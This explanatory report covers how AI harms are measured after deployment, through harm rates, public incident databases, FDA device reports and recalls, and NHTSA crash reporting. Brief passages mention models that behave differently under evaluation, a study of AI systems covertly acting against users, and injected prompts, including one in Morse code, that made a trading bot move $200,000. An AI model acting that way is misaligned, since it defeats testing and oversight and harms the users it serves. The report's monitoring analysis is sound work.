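# How to establish whether deployed AI systems are causing harm

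## What has to be shown, and why it is hard to see

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system, or of its effects, once the system is in use. Examples include a hospital checking a diagnostic tool's results against later biopsies and a transport agency collecting crash reports from operators of self-driving cars. Regulators, auditors, deployers and developers all depend on it to find out whether a system is hurting people. Deployers are the organisations that put AI systems to use, such as hospitals, banks and police forces, and developers are the organisations that build them, which EU law calls "providers". The practice is young. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but little agreement on methods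 or even on terms.

### Four questions about one case

In an invented case, a city's benefits office buys a model from a software company to score every new application. Those scoring above a threshold go to an investigator, who withholds payment until the check is over. One claimant, a single mother, waits seven weeks. The investigator finds nothing wrong and releases the money, but by then she owes two months' rent. Anyone who wants to know whether the model is hurting people has to find out four things: whether harm occurred, whether an AI system played a part, whether the system caused the harm, and how often such harm happens for a given amount of use.

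Harm means an injury, loss or violation of rights that a person or group suffers. The mother's debt is a harm. If the office picked her because of her sex, the investigation may also be a harm, and it would be one even if her money had come on time. *Name it to tame it*, an explainer from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), separates harms that can be counted, such as financial loss, from those that are hard to count, such as damage to a reputation. The mother's debt can be counted, but it isn't in the office's file on her, which reads "closed, no irregularity". The unpaid rent appears only in her landlord's accounts.

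In this report, an incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system led to harm. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, as when an investigator notices that a flag rests on a mistyped income and cancels the check the same day. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reproduces the OECD definition, which covers events that lead "directly or indirectly" to harm and calls events that could plausibly do so hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Two bodies that publish totals of "incidents" may therefore be counting different things.

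People who are harmed often don't know whether an AI system played a part. The office wrote to the mother only that her application was under review. A neighbour's tip, a random check or a caseworker's hunch could also have sent her file to an investigator, and ruling these out requires a log (an automatic record of what a system received, did and produced). Even if the log shows that the model flagged her, the model's role in the harm still has to be established. Perset and colleagues propose a reporting form on which the system may be listed as the direct cause of an incident, a contributing factor, or a safeguard that failed to act. The form also has entries for overreliance or misuse by users, human error and a breach of the law, and several may be ticked. If the investigator could have paid the mother during the check and chose not to, at least two entries apply.

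Attribution means showing that the AI system caused the harm. This requires knowing or estimating what would have happened without the system. Before the office had the model, its staff chose which applications to investigate. If they would have chosen the mother's application too, the model changed nothing for her. Nobody can observe what would have happened to her without the model, so attribution in a single case rests on reconstruction and judgement. Across thousands of claimants, it can rest on a statistical comparison between people the model scored and similar people it did not score.

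The frequency of harm is measured as a rate, which is harm divided by exposure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". In practice it is an amount of use, such as miles driven, decisions made or conversations held. Suppose that in its last year without the model the office received 10,000 applications and carried out 600 investigations that found nothing. In its first year with the model, it received 20,000 applications and carried out 1,000 such investigations. The count rose by two thirds, but the rate fell from 6 to 5 per cent. Now suppose that applications from single parents rose from 2,000 to 4,000 between those years, and that investigations of them that found nothing rose from 120 to 400. The rate for single parents rose from 6 to 10 per cent, even though the overall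 rate fell.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point in a heading, "The Denominator Defines the Question". Dividing by applications measures the burden on applicants, whereas dividing by investigations would measure how well the office picks its targets. Mengesha and colleagues make the choice explicit by having the analyst fill in a template that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. For the office, it might read, "Among single parents whose applications the model scores, how many per calendar year lose income to an investigation that finds nothing?" They also warn that a raw count of incidents depends on the amount of use and people's readiness to report, as well as on the harm rate.

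None of the 400 single parents could have noticed the rise from 6 to 10 per cent, because each of them saw only their own letter and delay. Some harms exist only as a difference between groups, and somebody needs the records of all the claimants to detect them.

### Who can see what

Part of the difficulty is that a scoring model may combine its inputs through thousands or millions of numerical weights, set in training rather than written by a programmer. Reading the weights does not reveal why the mother received her score. Explanation tools recover some of the reason by estimating which inputs or internal steps led to an output. The model is also only one of several components, and participants in NIST's workshops described how hard it is to piece together logs from systems spread over many machines.

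Running a case through the system again may not reproduce the original output, because many AI systems, especially language models, choose their output partly at random. Suppose the office adds a language model that summarises each file for the investigator, and that it invents an undeclared job in one summary out of 200. An auditor who puts the mother's file through it 20 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no error at all. Unless the original summary was logged, nobody can recover what the investigator read.

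Secrecy also hides evidence of harm, and it has more than one motive. The software company may treat its weights, training data and test results as trade secrets. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that even figures on which industries use a model could reveal market opportunities to competitors. Privacy is a more legitimate reason for withholding data, since the office cannot hand its claimants' files to any researcher who asks. Some organisations keep quiet out of self-interest, and a participant in the NIST workshops spoke of a "lack of incentives to report incidents". Lin and colleagues observe that the developer or operator usually has the fullest record of use and failures, but also a stake in what the record shows. They do not dismiss operators' own analyses, because outsiders often lack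 the data to do any, but they ask operators to disclose their definitions and methods, and others to repeat the work where they can.

The remaining information is scattered. Stein and colleagues sort the information that arises after release into three classes, each usually held by a different party. They wrote about language-based systems, but their scheme also fits the benefits office.

| Class of information | What it includes | Who usually holds it | In the benefits office |
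|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Which applications and industries use a model, and how much | The model's host, often its developer | The company's list of cities that bought the model |
| Application usage | What people use the application for; logs; user feedback | The application's developer or the deployer | Scores, flags, and what investigators did with them |
| Impacts and incidents | Harms, near misses, effects on groups and on society | No single party; mostly outside observers | Late payments, unpaid rent, complaints |

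The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model, normally keeps the model. Where a developer publishes the weights, anyone can inspect the model, but anyone can also run it on a private machine, and no central party has data on that use. The deployer knows its own decisions but often knows little about how the model works. Users and the people affected know what happened to them but often do not know that a model was involved. A regulator starts with none of this information and has to request it, compel others to provide it or collect it independently. One company can fill several roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, where it is developer, host and application provider. Even then, OpenAI has no record of much of what happens to users after a conversation ends.

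A harm rate takes its numerator from the last row of the table and its denominator from one of the other two, so in most cases no single party can calculate it. This is the main practical reason behind Stein and colleagues' argument that governments should link the three classes, which they call "interconnected" monitoring. There has been some progress since. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions anonymised usage statistics from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it describes disclosure as limited overall, application data as rarely standardised, and the voluntary incident databases as hard to combine.

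### Why tests before release do not settle it

Even careful testing before deployment can leave biases in a system, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check, a real counterpart of the invented model. Smart Check picked out welfare applications for an employee to examine. Its entry in the algorithm register on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site, describes a model that used 15 data points, learned from historical data and went through a bias analysis. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data from its live use. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of their project, tests revealed bias and the city revised the model, but some biases remained in a pilot on real applications, including against women, and the city scrapped the system. The journalists' own account, on the same site, describes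 officials who followed recommended practice and spent a great deal of time and money.

Conditions that are fixed in a test can change in real use. The people who apply next year may differ from those in the test data, and investigators may come to trust the flags more than they should. Changes in rules and rents also affect how well scores match reality, which is one form of what engineers call drift. Some general-purpose models can distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific assessment.

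Even a test that measures behaviour perfectly gives only a failure rate per test item, while harm depends on how often the situation comes up. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of such requests in real traffic. Suppose a system receives ten million requests and fails on 1 per cent of the dangerous ones. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, it fails 10 times, but if one in 100 is, it fails 1,000 times. In the paper's own comparison, sexual content and violent extremism had similar refusal rates in the benchmark, yet the estimated real-world occurrence of sexual content was about ten times higher. Developers cannot have complete traffic figures before release, because the figures come from use. Ziosi and colleagues go further, arguing that evaluation results "alone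 cannot express risk", since risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

### What people who monitor AI systems lack

In a NIST study published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues asked practitioners what makes it hard to establish whether deployed AI systems are causing harm. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from outside government, and one with 157 attendees from its AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts took part. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from 87 papers by theme. The study catalogues what practitioners and researchers find difficult, but it does not estimate how much harm goes unnoticed. It also leans towards academia. At the largest workshop, about 84 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42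 as deployers or distributors, though people could choose more than one role.

The study divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service runs consistently
- human factors, which covers how people and the system interact
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and standards
- large-scale impacts, meaning wide downstream effects on people

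The benefits office could do well on several of these and never learn about the unpaid rent. Its servers could run reliably and the model's accuracy could hold steady while false flags harmed people whom nobody contacted afterwards. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues see as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

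In the study, the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools comes first among the gaps that cut across all six categories. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. A related barrier is that, after release, the correct answers needed to check outputs often arrive late, are expensive or never come. The office, for example, learns the truth only about the claimants it investigates, so it cannot tell how much fraud the model misses or whether the groups the model flags most are those with the most irregularities.

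Information sharing is the other large gap. Participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and Rao and colleagues found complaints in the literature they reviewed that there is no central body to receive reports. Public incident databases exist, but each uses its own criteria, and participants thought they depended too much on news coverage. Some also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get.

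### Finding no harm and having no means of finding it

An office that searches only its own payment records can truthfully report that it has found no harm. Mengesha and colleagues list "sparse or missing data treated as absence of harm" among the basic problems with incident counts. An office may receive no complaints because the model causes no problems, or because the office never tells claimants about the model, since people rarely complain about a system they have not heard of.

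A finding of no harm requires a search that would have found harm, and the number of cases checked limits how much harm the finding can rule out. Say the model flags 2,000 applications a year, and the office telephones 300 of those claimants, chosen at random. All of them answer, and none has been evicted. The usual statistical rule of thumb sets the 95 per cent upper limit at three divided by the number of cases checked, so the true rate could still be close to 1 per cent, or nearly 20 evictions a year, and without the calls the office could not set any upper limit.

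There is an evidence gap when nobody recorded the information needed to judge whether a system is causing harm, or when somebody lost it, withheld it or never looked for it. Mengesha and colleagues would have analysts acknowledge such gaps. Their method gives no estimate when the plausible range for a harm spans more than a factor of 100 or experts cannot agree on a range, and they treat that abstention as "a valid finding in its own right". Amsterdam had better evidence because it had checked its model's results on live applications. A city that ran the same model without that check would have had the same bias but no record of it.

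## Public incident databases

Several organisations keep public, searchable lists of harms involving AI, built mostly from news stories. The lists don't depend on cooperation from developers or deployers. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as still the primary record of AI harm. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

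### From event to entry

On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus on a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, moved left to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. No one was injured. The city posted a notice suspending the service, and by the middle of the month the AI Incident Database listed the crash on its front page as Incident 1825.

Every entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) starts with a source that a contributor submits through a web form. In the AIID, each source is a report and each event is an incident, so one incident can have many reports. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to search the existing records first. If the event is already there, editors add the new source to that incident, as they do with any later lawsuit or regulator's finding about the same event. Otherwise, they have to establish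 that the source describes a specific event, with an identifiable AI system, an actual or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence. They also apply a "but-for test", asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This is a limited check on causation, because editors have only published accounts to work from.

An editor who accepts an event writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the alleged developer, deployer and victims. The database records allegations, so the facts of an accepted event may be unconfirmed. Atherton and McGregor state that the database does not "independently adjudicate every factual claim". In the Toyooka case, the city itself said the cause was unknown.

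According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, and 123 named contributors had sent 84 per cent of them. Most contributors submitted articles they came across in their ordinary reading, though some run keyword alerts. The AIID's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people reads.

The OECD monitor works from the news automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each story passes through five steps:

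1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening. The monitor takes the groups with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated.
3. The models label each article in a group separately, and the group takes the most common label.
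4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as country and type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The published procedure lists no human check of individual entries, and the OECD states that it does not verify the articles.

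A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also takes submissions from the public. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the three collections' definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. AIAAIC includes events that only potentially cause harm, and the AIID includes near misses, whereas the OECD reserves "incident" for harm that has happened. The boundaries also differ in other ways. In November 2026 the OECD monitor listed a data breach at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as an incident. The breach exposed Korean companies' account data through a flaw in third-party software. The AIID's rules appear to exclude such a case, because no AI component caused the exposure.

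The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to sort the AIID's reports under five classification schemes, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Because the tracker draws on the same reports, a trend that appears in both it and the AIID counts as only one piece of evidence.

### Size and growth

The AIID held just over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By mid-November 2026, its numbering had reached 1,828. The *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly post on the database's blog, lists the numbers added from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and covers two later quarters (Atherton, February 2026 and August 2026). The other two rows below are inferred from the gaps in the numbering.

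| Period | Incident numbers | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 |

New entries rose from about 34 a month to about 60. The OECD monitor is roughly ten times larger. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries there in spring 2026 (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards), and by mid-November the OECD gave a total of about 19,027.

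An entry can cover one victim or thousands. In Incident 1585 in the AIID, the messaging service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly. Incidents 1477 and 1478 each cover a scam in Florida in which fraudsters sent fake pictures of a lost dog to a single household. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures of one system should count as one incident or many.

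### How a count can double while the harm rate falls

The number of entries in an incident database equals the amount a system is used, times the rate of harm per unit of use, times the share of harms that reach the database. For example, if a company's delivery robots sometimes injure pedestrians, the number of entries depends on how far the robots travel, how many injuries they cause per mile, and what share of those injuries is recorded in the database.

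| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips (exposure) | 10 million | 20 million |
| Injuries per million trips (harm rate) | 4 | 3 |
| Injuries | 40 | 60 |
| Share that become entries | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 |
| Database entries | 10 | 20 |

The count doubles even though each trip has become a quarter less dangerous. The number of people hurt rises by half, which neither the count nor the rate shows. The count can also hide an increase in harm. If the harm rate had doubled to 8 in the second year, there would have been 160 injuries. But the count would have stayed at 10 if newspapers had lost interest and only 1 in 16 injuries had become an entry.

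Two shifts in reporting probably affect incident counts at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that growing public attention to AI brings in more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper's judgement, which is not based on measurement, is that the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, a rising count would understate the growth in harm.

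The OECD tries to correct for media attention by also showing incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI news events, and it reports on the front page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that this percentage has fallen. The percentage depends on the amount of AI news rather than the amount of AI use, so it is not a rate of harm. It would fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices and nothing else changed. The same caution applies to *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper that sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some have grown as a proportion of coverage while others have shrunk. A theme may shrink because the harm has become rarer or because it is no longer surprising enough to report.

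Mengesha and colleagues hope to avoid some of these problems by comparing two periods, since a constant bias cancels out, but the bias has not always been constant. The OECD replaced its older classification software with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries since. At the AIID, the editors' research can change the mix of entries from one quarter to the next. Reports of manipulated election videos led Atherton to search Kosovo's local press and then work backwards through older stories. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

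### Which harms get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe six successive filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it, and get the record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of all cases survived each filter, fewer than 2 in 100 would become entries. The mother's case in the invented benefits office example would drop out at the second filter, because she never learned that a model had picked her application.

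The filters let through sudden and dramatic events far more easily than slow or scattered ones. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a fatal self-driving car crash, which is likely to be included, with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant loses a little, nobody has the money to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having noticed the pattern. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly act against their users' intentions, adds that journalists prefer novel and emotive stories, so technical failures without a death or a human victim tend to go unreported. It also found that some reports take months to appear in the databases.

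Public incident databases over-represent large companies that operate in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, acknowledges this limitation. In its data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have huge numbers of users and constant press attention, so the ranking is poor evidence that their products are more dangerous than others.

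Duplicates especially inflate the OECD's total. The monitor gathers articles for up to four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate entries. Coverage of a serious case can continue for years as lawsuits and analyses appear. Other entries describe a pattern or a possible future development rather than a single event. Examples dated 9 and 10 November 2026 include a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, a survey of US workers whose employers had replaced them with AI and then wanted them back, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

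Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composites, three individual cases remained.

Language models also introduce errors. The monitor's machine-written summary of a warning by Hyderabad's police commissioner describes hackers using AI agents, "resulting in significant financial fraud". Yet the machine-written explanation of the label classes the story as a hazard on the ground that no actual harm has occurred. The MIT tracker's developer acknowledged on the AI Incident Database's blog in April 2025 that the tool also still misclassified some incidents, and in June 2026 MIT reported a pilot comparing eight language models with expert reviewers. Readers can spot such mistakes by opening individual entries, but not by looking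 at a trend chart.

### Reading compliance from news stories

Some researchers use the entries as evidence of how well organisations govern their AI systems. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, checked AIID incidents from 2020 to 2026 for signs of the safeguards set out in the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and in a voluntary risk framework from NIST. They started with a snapshot of 1,365 records and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases that they considered irrelevant, which left 480. Software then searched the reports and the database's own fields for indicators of nine provisions. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted towards the provision on withdrawing a system. Each incident was rated as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence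 on each provision that applied.

In 77.1 per cent of the incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. Only 0.4 per cent showed evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before risky processing of personal data. In 57.5 per cent, the operator had recalled, suspended or removed the system, mostly in reaction to harm already done.

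Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders detected 456 of the 480 incidents, or 95 per cent. Organisations detected the other 24 through their own monitoring. Of those 24, 87.5 per cent counted as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of those detected by outsiders. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that governance failures are "pervasive" and that internal monitoring may be the most valuable single remedy.

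The paper lists several limits. Its sample contains publicly visible failures, and the AIID probably misses many that organisations find and fix themselves. The internal group is small, and organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in other respects. A lack of public documents may mean that a safeguard was missing or that it went unreported. The paper also leaves checking the automated coding against expert judgement to future research.

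These limits weaken the conclusions more than the study acknowledges. Suppose operators detect 600 of 1,000 failures through their own monitoring and outsiders detect the other 400. Operators fix most of theirs quietly, so only 15 reach the press, compared with 285 of those that outsiders detect. The database then holds 300 incidents, 95 per cent of them detected by outsiders, even though operators detected most of the failures. The study's 95 per cent is equally compatible with operators detecting most failures and with their detecting almost none.

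The comparison between the two groups is also partly circular. The coding for Article 72 is based in part on how an incident was detected, so an incident that an operator's monitoring caught starts out with evidence of monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues report that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but their statistical test cannot show how much of it the coding created. Publicity may widen the gap further. When a failure that an operator found becomes public, it is often because the operator announced it, and the announcement is likely to mention monitoring and corrective action.

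The 77.1 per cent figure is hard to interpret. A reporter covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to ask whether the software's developer had a monitoring plan. The figure also covers incidents from 2020 onwards and from many countries, but the EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, so an American police force's error in 2021 could not have breached it. The figure for impact assessments is even harder to interpret, because the paper's table of coded provisions omits the relevant article of the GDPR.

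The findings are accurate as a description of the public record. Published accounts of AI failures rarely include evidence of monitoring or impact assessments, and outsiders uncovered most of the known failures. A regulator could reasonably conclude that press coverage is unsuitable for checking compliance, but could not conclude that three quarters of operators fail to monitor their systems.

### What the entries can support

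The strongest argument for incident reports is that reports from real use can reveal failures nobody thought to test for. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues make this argument in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They propose a government reporting system, but news-based databases already reveal some of these failures. One AIID entry from May 2026 describes an X user who reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. Another describes a petition to a Brazilian labour court that reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI system. One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure can happen. Selection bias does not weaken that conclusion, because the conclusion is not about how often the failure happens. Testers can then check other systems for the same failure.

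The reports behind the entries can also help an analyst decide which events to count as harm and which population to treat as exposed. But the entries seldom explain causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes most of their information as high-level, good enough for broad classification. It mentions a chatbot whose offensive remarks about minorities were attributed to "distributional bias" using only public information. This explanation remains a hypothesis without the system's logs and training data.

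The databases can also set a lower bound, because there must be at least as many harms as real cases on record. Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with some double counting gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. For a narrow question, though, somebody has to check the entries first, as the fall from 77 to three shows. The minimum may also be far too low to indicate the scale of a problem. Using company data, the same researchers estimate that chatbots mishandle talk of self-harm in millions of US conversations a year.

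If a public incident database has ten verified entries about injuries caused by a company's delivery robots, a regulator can reject any claim that the robots never hurt anyone, and has good grounds to ask for the company's records of injuries and delivery trips. Without those records, the regulator cannot tell whether the company's robots are more dangerous than those of a rival with two entries, or whether they are getting safer.

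## Required reports on medical devices and vehicles

Regulators can sometimes compel a company to hand over its injury records. In the United States, makers of medical devices and cars had to report safety problems long before their products contained AI, and regulators now use the same powers over AI systems. Reports required by law can cover failures that no journalist would hear of. They have also allowed researchers to calculate a harm rate for one company's driverless cars, but there is still no such rate for most medical AI.

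### What device makers have to report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s device reporting rules, published in 1995, apply to manufacturers, importers and facilities that use devices, such as hospitals. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is usually 30 days, but five when the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Doctors and patients may report but do not have to (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026, *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*). The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

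Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE for reports from 2010 to 2023 on FDA-cleared AI devices. Their final dataset links 823 devices to 943 reports. Of these reports, 857 describe malfunctions, 84 describe injuries and two describe deaths.

A few products account for most of the reports. Of the 943 reports, 319 are for a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes, and 275 are for a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of the reports, compared with about 85 per cent for devices without AI. Their own breakdown by product code, the FDA's label for a type of device, does not support the 98 per cent figure, because the four largest codes contain only 776 reports, or 82 per cent.

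These totals do not show that either product is dangerous. MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, and the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Some of the glucose reports describe users' mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A low total does not show that a product is safe, either. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff watch patients' heart monitors remotely, has only two reports, but both describe emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

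Many reports also lack basic facts, more often than reports on medical devices in general.

| Information | Missing in reports on AI devices | Missing in reports on devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73 per cent figure may be too high, since the paper's counts of blank and "no information" entries add up to 610 of 943, or 65 per cent. The missing locations matter most for AI because a model that works well in a teaching hospital may do badly in a rural clinic, and nobody can look for that pattern in reports that don't give a location.

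Even a completed event category can mislead, because it records what happened to the patient and leaves readers to work out the cause from the narrative. Both reports filed as deaths concern users of the DarioHealth monitor, and the device reportedly did not cause either death. Another patient received a negative result from HeartFlow's cardiac analysis, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow filed the event as an injury, then traced the false negative to a human analyst's mistake.

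*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices. Of those reports, 16 per cent described actual harm, another 9 per cent described effects on the delivery of care, and 4 per cent described near misses. The 16 per cent is a share of reports, so it does not measure how many patients are harmed.

The number of reports on AI devices is also unclear. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 adverse events for 36 devices, about half the total that Babic and colleagues found. Researchers have to decide for themselves which reports involve AI products. Ong and colleagues found that most of the 20 regulators' databases they examined do not mark devices as AI. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices by hand, but its threshold for inclusion is unclear.

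### Faults that look like ordinary errors

Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues ask whether this is a malfunction. One case isn't enough to tell, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. If the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong with it. But the reporting system handles cases one at a time, and none of those patients' doctors has anything to report from a single case.

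Unrepresentative training data cause the same problem. A skin cancer tool trained mostly on pale skin might miss 10 of every 100 cancers in pale patients and 30 of every 100 in dark-skinned patients. A dermatologist who learned of one missed cancer would see the kind of error that every test makes. The difference would appear only when somebody sorted hundreds of confirmed diagnoses by skin colour, and MAUDE has no category for that finding.

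Drift goes unreported for a similar reason. A triage tool may lose accuracy as a hospital's patients change, even though no part of it has broken and there is no single event to report. Clinicians who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it rather than report it, so the regulator doesn't learn of the problem.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also file a quarterly update if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use have shifted. The update would include checks on whether similar patients get similar results. The reporting system would then cover some group-level faults, though a manufacturer can only report a shift it has noticed.

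### What recalls add

A recall is usually better evidence of a real fault than a single report, because it means the manufacturer has withdrawn or corrected the device. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. They also searched for warnings in MAUDE and in safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8 per cent), at a median of 458 days after authorisation.

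Of the 505 devices with a clinical performance study, 13 (2.6 per cent) were recalled, compared with 17 of the 218 without one (7.8 per cent) and 13 of the 180 for which the information was missing (7.2 per cent). Much of the difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues allowed for other characteristics of the devices. In their model, missing information raised the hazard of recall, meaning the chance of a recall at any given moment, by a factor of 1.39. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. The paper still lists missing information among the factors that increase risk, because Ren and colleagues required only an 80 per cent probability that the factor was above one.

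Hardware had a clearer association with recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1 per cent of standalone software. The adjusted factor was 4.45, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66. Equipment can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, so part of the 4.8 per cent may reflect ordinary engineering faults.

The cohort also gives a rough idea of how much warning the reports provide. Ren and colleagues found nothing in either MAUDE or the European notices for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though they matched records by manufacturer and device name and may have missed some. Manufacturers recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources. That proportion may overstate the warning, because a European notice announces a manufacturer's corrective action and may concern the same fault that led to the recall.

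### The crash reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required reports on crashes involving automated driving since 2021. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025 and run until April 2028. The order applies only to the companies it names, of which there were 106 as of May 2026. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require the human driver to stay engaged throughout.

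A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the driver took over just before the impact or wrongly believed the system was still driving. The reporting deadline depends on the consequences of the crash.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
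|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

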